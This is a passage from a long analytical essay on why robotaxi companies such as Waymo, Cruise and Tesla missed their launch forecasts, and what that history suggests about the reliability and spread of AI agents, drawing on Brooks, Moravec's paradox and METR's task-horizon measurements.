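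School buses are common, and American drivers learn that they must stop for one with flashing red lights. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) says that Waymo's cars would stop for a bus and then move off before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and tested it on school buses in Austin in December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the violations continued in January, by which time the city's school district had counted 24. In November 2026 NHTSA was still asking whether the remedy had worked.

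Roadworks are common too. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that closed a ramp. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In November, after the July recall, California banned Waymo from its freeways because the cars had again entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. These look like ordinary engineering problems that have proved hard to fix. Tech Brew likewise argues that many robotaxi failures happen in situations too common to call edge cases.

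Two things weaken this evidence. Recalls are a biased sample, since a regulator is more likely to notice a fault that repeats than a hundred different faults that each happen once. "School bus" may also be too broad a category. A bus seen from a side street, a bus half hidden by a lorry and a bus whose stop arm is folding back could each need a separate fix, so a common hazard may have its own long tail. Whether the tail looks heavy depends partly on how finely one divides situations.

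A better test is to count how often each kind of failure repeats. Each of Koopman's imaginary cars would have about 1,000 failures in a billion miles. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, virtually every failure would be of a kind that occurred more than once. If there were 100,000 kinds, about 99% of the failures would be the only one of their kind. Statisticians use the share of such one-offs to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, a method called the Good–Turing estimate. A company with good failure records can apply it at any time, although the result depends on how it draws the categories. The company could also plot its failure rate against miles driven, to see whether ten times the driving cuts the rate tenfold, as in the thin tail, or only threefold, as in the heavy tail.

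Public evidence suggests that companies missed their target dates for different reasons. GM promised fleets for 2019 while its test cars still struggled with double-parked vehicles and traffic cones. Those hazards are too common to be part of the long tail, so Cruise was late because its cars couldn't yet handle ordinary driving. The tail matters most for Musk's privately owned car, which would have to work on every road and in every season, with no company to keep it off the road when rain is coming. The evidence for Waymo is mixed. It met new hazards, such as the flood in San Antonio, as it entered new places, but it also kept failing at old ones. Money, regulation and slow data collection also held back the whole industry.

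The stops in which Waymo's cars need remote help may be the most informative data, because they far outnumber its crashes and recalls. If a dozen causes accounted for most of these stops, engineers could expect to eliminate most of them within a few years. If there were thousands of causes, each responsible for only a few stops, Waymo would need its remote staff for much longer, and cars that don't need remote staff would be further away than its recent progress suggests.

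## What else delayed driverless cars?

People also blame the missed dates on costs, permits, the pandemic and investors who gave up. Each of these held up some companies, but it delayed the arrival of driverless cars only if they would have arrived sooner without it. For example, a six-month wait for a permit doesn't delay them if the software needs another three years.

### Cost

A robotaxi company saves a driver's pay but has to buy the car and its sensors, clean and charge the car, and employ people to help when it gets stuck. *Driverless Cars Stall*, a review of 2019 from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, was expensive and scarce. Some companies built their own, and others fitted fewer sensors to each car and so collected less data.

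Once a car is busy, its hardware adds far less to the cost of each ride than a safety driver does. At 125 rides a week, a Waymo gives about 32,500 rides in five years. If the car and its sensors cost $150,000, an invented figure, they would add about $4.60 to the cost of each ride, and a $50,000 car would add about $1.50. A safety driver for 16 hours a day at $25 an hour would cost $400 a day, or about $22 for each of the car's 18 daily rides. A company can save that money only when its software is good enough to drive alone, so the cost problem was largely due to software.

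Empty driving adds to the cost. In California in the third quarter of 2026, the average ride was 4.25 miles, but Waymo's cars drove about 8.2 miles for each ride. Hubbard also found that the cars needed remote help as often per mile as in the second quarter, so the amount of help grew as fast as the mileage.

Waymo expanded anyway. Alphabet's "Other Bets", which includes Waymo, lost $7.51 billion in 2025, according to the finance site Parameter. Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* reports that Waymo provided 15 million rides that year, so the loss would come to about $500 per ride if all of it were Waymo's. Investors still put another $16 billion into Waymo in early 2026.

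Waymo did not wait for cheaper cars either. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that its newest hardware costs a fraction of what the previous generation did. But ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reported only about 300 of the new cars in August, out of a fleet of nearly 4,000. Waymo had reached ten cities almost entirely with converted Jaguars. Cost better explains why companies such as GM gave up, and it will limit how many robotaxis there are.

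### Permits and liability

Texas is a natural test of whether permits were the main obstacle. A 2017 bill explicitly allowed automated cars on the state's roads with or without a human operator. The Texas House Research Organization recorded GM and Waymo testifying for it and nobody against. The bill also stopped cities from adding their own rules, according to Government Technology's *Texas Senate Unanimously Approves Bill to Create Self Driving Vehicle Standards*. The law took effect that September. Until May 2026, Texas required little more than cameras, insurance and the ability to obey traffic laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

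Driverless cars spread slowly in Texas. Waymo closed its research site in Austin in November 2019, and Cruise did not open there until December 2022. Musk had predicted 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 Tesla had registered 42 in the whole state, compared with 577 for Waymo and 317 for Avride, a smaller competitor. In March 2026, Electrek estimated from sightings that only four to eight Teslas in Austin were running without a safety monitor on board.

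Tesla builds cars in large numbers, so it was not short of vehicles, and Waymo's larger fleet shows that the state's rules allowed hundreds more. The most likely remaining obstacle is that Tesla's software was not ready, or that Tesla could not yet show that it was. In California, however, Tesla lacked the approvals for driverless rides, so it could not have offered them even with perfect software.

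Waiting for regulatory approval probably delayed Waymo's driverless service in San Diego by a few weeks at most once the company was ready. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Waymo would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas. California's regulator approved the San Diego service in mid-August (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). About two weeks later, Waymo began admitting riders in San Diego, Tampa and Denver together (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Tampa and Denver did not need California's approval, yet they opened no earlier than San Diego. The delay could have been longer if Waymo held those two cities back for a joint launch.

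Rules had more effect on where Waymo expanded and what companies could build. All four cities where Waymo opened in February 2026 were in Texas or Florida, and GM needed a federal exemption for its car without pedals.

Whether liability delayed driverless cars is harder to test. When software replaces the driver, the company can expect to face claims in every state that would otherwise fall on the driver. Waymo has expanded despite this risk, so liability cannot be prohibitive for a company with a good crash record and a rich parent company. It may be a bigger obstacle to selling driverless cars, because the maker could be liable for cars it does not maintain.

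### The pandemic, investors and crashes

The pandemic came too late to explain many of the missed dates. By the end of 2019, GM had dropped its launch date and Ford had admitted to being too optimistic. Lockdowns in 2020 interrupted test driving and kept passengers at home, but Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix that October. Without the pandemic, it might have opened some months earlier.

Investors mostly withdrew after progress had disappointed them. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and Lyft did the same in 2021. Even with steady funding from Alphabet, Waymo took eleven years from its start in 2009 to launch its first public driverless service. The withdrawals may still have slowed the field. With five more years of funding, Argo AI might have reached ten cities before Waymo did, though nothing in its record makes that likely.

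Severe crashes stopped individual companies from driving. For example, Uber stopped for several months after its test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise stopped after its accident in 2023. Waymo kept driving after both crashes.

### A slow way to learn

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with Waymo's roughly two decades of development, with painstaking field trials at each stage. A chess program can play a huge number of games in an afternoon, and the rules determine who won. A car company has to drive its cars until something goes wrong, work out why, change the software and drive them again. It may discover some faults only after launch. For example, Waymo sent idle cars to a parking lot beside some apartments, where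 they crowded together and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

The size of the fleet determines how long each round takes. By the rule of three, showing that an update fails less than once per million miles takes three million miles without a failure. At the pace of Google's test fleet before 2016, one such check would have taken about 15 years. By March 2026 Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week and could finish the same check in five or six days. A new company needs a large fleet to learn quickly, but it has to pay a safety driver in every car until it has learned enough to remove the drivers. After that, it should learn much faster.

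Simulation relieves some of this pressure. In a closed-loop simulation, the other traffic reacts to what the car does, which it can't do in a replayed recording. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can start from a real encounter with a car going the wrong way and generate new camera and lidar images as the scene changes. But according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace driverless miles. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that this argument favours Waymo, whose biggest advantage is its head start in such miles. Tesla's record partly supports the argument, though. Tesla's customers drive far more miles with its supervised system than Waymo's fleet does without drivers, yet Tesla didn't remove its own safety monitors until more than five years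 after Waymo opened near Phoenix.

### Why Waymo sped up

Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 and San Francisco in 2024, then added Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to EVMagz. Miami became its sixth city in January 2026, and by 24 February Waymo had ten. It added those last five cities in less than two months, after taking more than four years to add the previous four.

Dolgov says that Waymo took about eight years from its first driverless operation to having riders in four cities, and then opened four in a day. Those four launches, in February, followed months of preparation. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) had announced driverless driving in those cities and Miami the previous November. Even so, three months from driverless testing to public rides is fast. New permits do not explain the speed, since three of the four cities were in Texas, where the law was more than eight years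 old.

Dolgov credits a change in the software. The version that Waymo opened near Phoenix used many small AI models for separate jobs. For the next version, which it took to San Francisco, Waymo made AI the "backbone" and collected data across the United States. Dolgov calls this "the big discontinuous jump", but Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that the company moved gradually to fewer, larger models.

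The methods kept changing after 2022. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents a 2023 Waymo system that predicts how road users will move, much as a language model predicts the next word. Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* (October 2024) describes a "foundation model" that combines driving experience with general knowledge from language models. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers adapt this large model into a driver, a simulator and a "critic" that judges the driving, and then use these to train smaller, faster versions. The driver practises in the simulator and the critic scores it, so some of the learning no longer requires driving on real roads.

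Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives a similar account from outside Waymo. Programmers once decided what the software should record about each vehicle, such as its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Now the system learns during training which details matter. Tesla replaced its older code with this approach around 2023 and began driverless rides in January 2026. The timing is consistent with the new methods having caused the faster expansion, but the article relies largely on the companies' papers and interviews, so it is not independent proof.

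Measurements partly support this. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained driving models of different sizes at Waymo on data from 5.6 million miles driven by humans. The models improved predictably with more computing power, including in closed-loop simulation. For the same computing budget, the best language model was about 50 times as large as the best driving model, which suggests that driving needs more data for a model of a given size. But *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that performance in closed-loop tests did not keep improving with more data alone. Its models learned by copying human drivers, whereas Waymo also trains by trial and error in simulation.

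By 2026, Waymo also had a larger fleet, more money and more practice running depots, and nobody has published a way to separate these effects from the effect of better AI. The older software was good enough for one Phoenix suburb in 2020, so better AI mattered more for expanding the service than for starting it. Dolgov also said Waymo could not have succeeded in 2015, because it lacked the necessary AI and computing power. If he is right, Musk's forecast that year had almost no chance of coming true, whatever regulators or investors did.

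### Several conditions at once

A robotaxi launch needs safe software, affordable cars, permits, funding and a working support operation at the same time. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being ready by the target date. A manager who checks them one by one will think each is likely to be ready, but if they are independent, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Such conditions are often correlated. If the software works on time, investors will be more willing to fund the project and regulators more willing to approve it. If success with the software raised the chance of each of the other four to 95%, the chance of all five would be 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or 65%. If all five always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. Multiplying the separate estimates can therefore make a plan look much less likely to succeed than it is.

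Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten such probabilities to reach their estimate of 0.4% for AI that can do nearly all valuable work by 2043. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives low odds. They answer the objection about correlation by saying that they estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions had been met. For example, they assumed that companies would build chip factories much faster if the AI worked. They also assumed that success would make regulation and war more likely, so correlation does not always raise the estimate. Their method is sound, but slightly underestimating each of the ten conditional probabilities would make the final estimate far too low.

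People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Planners imagine each step going to plan and leave out the many ways a step could go wrong. A common remedy is to start from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and adjust the estimate only for differences supported by good evidence.

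In August 2016, there were few driverless taxi projects to compare against, and none had finished. But Google, the leader, had been working for seven years and still had safety drivers in its cars. Ford promised a high-volume taxi within about five years, in effect betting that it could go much faster than Google. Planners today have more cases to learn from. Waymo took eleven years to open a public service, Cruise took seven to get one driverless car onto San Francisco's streets, and Tesla began driverless rides ten years after Musk said they were two years away. Uber, Lyft and Ford never got that far, so counting only the companies that did would make the job look easier than it was.

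### Years or months?

The table gives estimates of how much sooner driverless taxis would have reached ten American cities if each cause had been absent. The delays overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Cause | Delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software that could not drive safely enough alone | Years | High |
| Slow learning from road miles | Years | Moderate |
| Cost of cars and support staff | Months for Waymo, though it helped drive out rivals | Moderate |
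| Permits | Months | Fairly high |
| Liability | Probably months | Low |
| The pandemic | Months at most | Fairly high |
| Withdrawal of capital | Probably months | Low |
| Suspensions after crashes | Months | Moderate |

There is perhaps an 80% chance that the software and the slow learning together account for more than half of the delay. Their separate contributions are much harder to estimate, because road miles were one of the main ways to improve the software. Newer companies that start with modern AI methods may help to settle this. If they reach a public driverless service in three or four years, earlier companies were mainly waiting for better AI. If they also need about a decade, the slow collection of road experience was probably the bigger obstacle.

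## Is driving an easier problem than the work AI agents do?

Driverless cars had to wait mainly for software that could drive safely alone. Some people have used the length of that wait to argue that AI in general is far off. The argument runs:

1. A general AI, meaning one that can do whatever a person can, could drive a car.
2. Driving is among the easier things people do.
3. Machines have taken far longer than expected to learn it.
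4. So general AI, which must also do much harder things, is a long way off.

The missed dates support the claim that machines were slow to learn to drive, but it is much less certain that driving is easy. That matters for forecasts about AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. If driving were easier than the work agents do, cars that drive anywhere should have come before AI agents.

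### Two versions of the argument

Brooks argued in 2019 that human-level AI logically cannot arrive before self-driving cars, because a human-level AI ought to be able to drive. He called a self-driving car a "lower bound" on human-level intelligence, and a very low one. If Urmson was right that driverless cars were 30 to 50 years away, human-level AI could not arrive before about 2049. Some readers objected that cities might rebuild their roads to suit the cars. Brooks replied that this was irrelevant, because a human-level AI would still have to be able to drive.

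That is true by definition, but it supports less than Brooks concluded. He called the experts interviewed in a recent book "wildly optimistic" about human-level AI, although their average forecast was 2099, which is consistent with a lower bound between 2049 and 2069. He didn't estimate how much longer human-level AI would take than driving, which he needed to do to show that their forecasts were too early.

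The bound also depends on how general AI arrives. If a laboratory built a general AI in 2035 without ever working on cars, that AI could learn to drive, and Urmson's estimate would turn out to be wrong. Slow progress on cars is therefore evidence of a late date for general AI only if the same obstacles hold back both. The bound also doesn't apply to an AI that can do only some human work, so an agent that writes excellent software but cannot drive is consistent with everything Brooks wrote.

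Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated driving as evidence rather than a strict bound. They called self-driving "child's play" compared with general AI, because baby animals and tiny insects can cross unfamiliar ground without bumping into things. They added that people have taught an orangutan, rats and goldfish to drive in a rudimentary way. They reasoned that if machines still struggle with something a goldfish can begin to learn, the algorithms for general AI may be some way off.

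Their estimate of 0.4% depends less on driving than this language suggests. The history of self-driving is most relevant to two steps in the estimate. They gave a 60% chance that someone would invent the necessary algorithms by 2043, and a 40% chance that AI would then learn faster than people do. Raising both to 100% would lift the final estimate only to about 1.7%. Most of their pessimism comes from the cost of computing, the supply of chips and robots, and the risk of war or regulation.

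### Is driving easy?

Driving seems easy because most adults can learn it in a few months. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec warned that how easy people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, he wrote, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has worked on the senses and muscles for a very long time, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. As a result, people are so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how difficult these skills are.

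Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, narrowed this explanation. Evolution should have refined a skill heavily only if it is old and being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. People differ little in such skills, and Erdil thinks people mistake this lack of variation for ease. This would suggest that machines will catch up sooner in skills where the best people are far better than average, such as mathematics.

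Driving relies on old skills, such as judging speed and guessing where another creature is about to go, even though cars are too recent for people to have evolved to drive them. On this view, the goldfish example supports the opposite conclusion from the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine a skill that humans share with fish. Steering towards a target is also much simpler than handling a junction full of cyclists.

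Christiano gave a similar reply in 2023, when he wrote about his lost bets. He argued that humans evolved to be excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could easily be at least as hard for a machine as engineering or science. He noted that researchers had taken this possibility seriously well before 2016, so it was not an excuse he made up after the cars were late.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts the paradox itself. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has tested it by comparing how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, which leaves only the tasks that fit the paradox. Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning about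 real situations needs common sense, which may depend on the same ancient mechanisms as seeing and moving.

These objections would weaken any attempt to use the paradox to predict the next breakthrough, but they don't support the claim that driving is easy for machines. People find driving easy, but that is misleading evidence about machines if Moravec was right, and no evidence at all if Narayanan is right.

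### Theorems before cars

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. At that time, nobody could buy a car that drives itself everywhere. A forecaster who ranked the two tasks by how hard they are for humans would have wrongly expected the car first, because hundreds of millions of people can drive and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis.

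Erdil's ranking has been more accurate so far. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before plumbing, car repair and surgery. This was a fairly safe forecast, since language models could already write useful code and no robot could fix a sink.

The comparison with the proof is a little unfair to cars, though, because a proof has to succeed only once and the people looking for it can discard every failed attempt. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, 500 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one proof. A car that drove safely on 99% of its trips would crash on about five trips in 500, and no regulator would allow it on the road. In this respect, the proof is more like a demonstration drive than a taxi service. It shows that AI can reach the top of a very hard field before it can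 drive everywhere, but it doesn't show that AI can do ordinary office work reliably.

The proof doesn't refute Brooks's bound, since an AI that can't drive everywhere can't do everything a person can. But the bound has become less useful. People who worry or hope about AI mostly care about its effects on science, jobs and security, and an AI could change all of these without being able to drive.

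### Work that needs a body

The argument from driving is stronger for physical work, where machines face many of the same difficulties as cars. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He also wrote that nobody had shown a robot that could repeatedly do even one of the main jobs in caring for an old person, such as helping them out of bed. The food-delivery robots now on some pavements involve at least three people per delivery: a person who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who steps in when the robot has problems.

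Brooks has a commercial interest here, because his company, Robust AI, sells a different kind of robot. Its machines work in warehouses and factories without remote operators, and any nearby worker can grab one and redirect it. This suggests the setting matters as much as the robot, since a warehouse has wide aisles and trained staff.

In some ways driving is easier to automate than other physical work. Roads have painted lanes and written rules, millions of drivers provide examples to copy, and a car should avoid touching anything. A care robot has to touch and lift people, and it can't respond to uncertainty by stopping halfway through a lift. Other household jobs leave more room for error than driving, because the robot can move slowly and most mistakes would do only minor damage, such as breaking a plate.

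Even in robotics, progress could come quickly after a long wait. Narayanan warns that Moravec's paradox gives false comfort about robotics. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until about 2012, when deep learning suddenly improved object recognition. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book.

### Driving and agent work compared

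"Agent work" covers everything from fixing a bug to negotiating a contract, and some of it is much more like driving than the rest. The table compares driving with writing software, which is the best-developed use of agents. It also gives examples of agent work that lacks software's advantages.

| Feature | Driving | An agent writing software | Agent work that is closer to driving |
|---|---|---|---|
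| Time to react | Fractions of a second | Minutes or hours, if the user will wait | Live phone calls |
| Chance to check and undo | The car can stop, but nobody can undo a crash | The agent can run tests and restore an earlier version | Sending money or private data |
| Cost of one error | Possibly several deaths | Usually a failed test and another attempt | Faults in hospital or banking systems |
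| Cost of a practice attempt | Road miles, partly replaced by simulation | Computing time on an isolated copy | Tasks that take months or need real customers |
| Limits on computing | The computer has to fit in the car and run on its power | The model can run in a data centre | Controlling a robot |
| Automatic scoring | Crashes are easy to count but rare, and good driving is hard to define | Tests give an immediate but imperfect score | Legal arguments and business strategy |

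Several of the agents' other advantages depend on having time. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second, so its software has to act on its first answer. An agent can write an answer, look for mistakes and start again. Suppose it gets 10% of tasks wrong, and a check catches nine in ten of the errors and sends them back to be fixed. The share of tasks done correctly then rises from 90% to about 99% without any improvement to the model. The gain is smaller if the check misses the same errors the agent does, as may happen when the same model wrote both the code and the tests.

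Christiano likewise argued that, even for humans, driving depends unusually heavily on constant vigilance, since long stretches are easy but a mistake at a rare moment is disastrous. Programmers can think about their code and test it. He therefore thought that people who expect reliability problems to hold back all AI as much as they held back cars are relying too heavily on one example.

An agent can also use a much larger model than a self-driving car can. In an interview with Karpathy, Patel guessed that the models in self-driving cars have only tens of millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) because they have to respond so quickly. Karpathy thought the general point was roughly right, but added that agents serving huge numbers of users would face limits on speed too.

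Automatic scoring may be the most important difference for learning. An agent can attempt thousands of programming problems overnight and learn from its score on each. Narayanan suggests that legal reasoning may improve more slowly because nobody can quickly and accurately score millions of legal arguments. Automatic scoring would also help explain why AI advanced so fast in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore limited evidence about professions in which experts disagree over what a good answer is.

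Karpathy disputes the idea that software is forgiving. He told Patel that faults in code that real users depend on can expose the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, and that the potential harm is "almost unbounded". He makes an exception for much casual programming, where little depends on the result. He thinks software may be the harder problem in other respects, since driving is one of thousands of things people do and software engineering covers far more ground.

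Patel said a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to match the record of human drivers, who make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. A thousand agents, each working at one programmer's pace, would do seven years of work in about two and a half days.

Karpathy is right about the worst cases, but companies already rely on code from programmers who make mistakes every week. They review the code, test it, release it to a few users first and keep backups, and they can do the same with an agent's code. These precautions take time, so they would reduce how much an agent saves. Driving has no equivalent precautions, because nobody can review a turn before the car makes it. Karpathy's comparison with driving fits best where companies skip the precautions or where an agent acts directly on live systems.

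Driving is probably harder for a machine than work it can check and repeat, including much programming. Driving may well be easier than running a company, where feedback takes years and it is hard to tell which decision caused a failure.

### How quickly use can spread

A robotaxi company needs cars, depots and months of preparation for each new city. A company with a working AI agent can offer it in many countries on the same day if the company has enough computing power. When Patel raised this difference, Karpathy accepted it and said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

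Patel also argued that today's language models already have much of the perception and common sense that self-driving companies spent years building. Moving them into a new kind of work should be like taking a robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, because the models still had many gaps. Waymo now starts service in new cities much faster than it did when they spoke, which makes the comparison more encouraging.

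However, copying software doesn't make people reorganise their work around it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argued that AI will spread like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its economic and social effects to take decades. As Second Thoughts summarises their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws then change to make full use of them. Narayanan's slides give the example of companies turning language models into AI code editors, which individuals then used to make simple apps.

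Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for delay. Benchmarks test what is easy to measure, so a model can pass the bar exam without being able to practise law. Much of what workers know is unwritten, so an AI can't learn it from documents. Safety concerns also slow adoption, with good reason. The health-records company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan also cites factories, where electric power took 40 years to replace steam.

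Surveys show that AI has spread quickly, but many people and companies use it lightly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that 62% of respondents used AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, reported using it every day.

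Estimates of how many companies use AI depend heavily on which companies researchers survey. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, though their use of agents was still at an early stage. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, found that only 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed 32% of workers, so larger firms were more likely to use it. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer parts of the business. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow reorganisation, but they come from a period when agents were much weaker than they are now.

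Brooks expects an even longer wait. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argued that people make bad predictions by confusing four processes. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can spread within months. Wide deployment typically takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the world economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale deployment. Self-driving cars are his example of slow hardware. He heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, first rode in one of Google's cars in 2012, and still regards Waymo's fleet as tiny.

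His software example is weaker. Brooks points out that Microsoft did not adopt Linux, a free operating system released in 1991, until 2012. But Microsoft sold the main competing system, so it had a strong reason to adopt Linux late. When a reader suggested that adoption cycles were getting shorter, Brooks dismissed this as the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* gives the reader some support. It found that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone about six, but that newer technologies have generally spread faster.

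Average adoption also matters less for some forecasts than for others. The slowest hospitals and banks affect when AI will change most jobs, but a few laboratories can use agents on their own code to speed up AI research without waiting for anyone else. Second Thoughts raises the related possibility that new companies built around AI could overtake established ones that are slow to change.

Brooks has become more generous about the technology itself. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (November 2026), he credits neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) with "tremendous success after success". He warns that they may still stop producing advances, as steam power did around 1900, but admits that nobody knows when. Steam had been transforming industry and transport for nearly two centuries by 1900, so the comparison gives little reason to expect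 AI to stall soon.

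## How reliable are AI agents, and how fast is that changing?

Some people expect AI agents to disappoint in the same way self-driving cars did. They argue that agents do well in demonstrations, but that nobody can safely hand work over to them until they have many nines of reliability, and that each nine takes years. If they are right, the dates AI companies now give for useful agents are too early. The strength of the argument depends on how often agents fail today, how quickly that is changing, and how many failures their users can tolerate.

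### Karpathy's decade of agents

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said this would be the decade of agents. He was responding to people in the industry who had promised the "year of agents", and he thought they were over-predicting. He used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive. But by a working agent he meant one that an employer would choose over an employee or an intern, and he thought that would take about ten years.

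Besides poor reliability, Karpathy listed abilities that agents lacked, such as operating a computer well and remembering what a user had told them. When Patel asked why it would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years in the field. He had seen people try to build agents too early, and had done so himself at OpenAI. There he worked on software that learned to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, before language models were good enough to support it.

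Karpathy's forecast has no resolution criterion, so people can already disagree about whether part of it has failed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that fits this definition might complete such tasks nearly every time or only one time in three, and an employer would want to know its success rate.

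Alyssa Vance explained in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) why test scores can be misleading about reliability. Benchmarks usually measure a model's average performance, but a self-driving car has to match how well people do in the worst cases. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly may lead a benchmark, but a car that got through only 95 of 100 junctions would be useless. An average can also hide inconsistency. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries would succeed on all five only 86% of the time.

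### How METR measures agents

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to attempt each task and usually takes the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not the agent's working time, since agents typically finish several times faster than people. Most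 tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times are for skilled people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so progress has sped up.

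Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the latest 80% horizon as 3 to 4 hours and the 50% horizon as at least 16 hours. Both figures come from METR's older set of 228 tasks, which has only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the scoring were faulty on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent could not score 99%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends.

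### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the missing figures in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and the risk is the same for every minute of human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If h is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). The horizon at success rate p is therefore:

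t = h × log₂(1/p)

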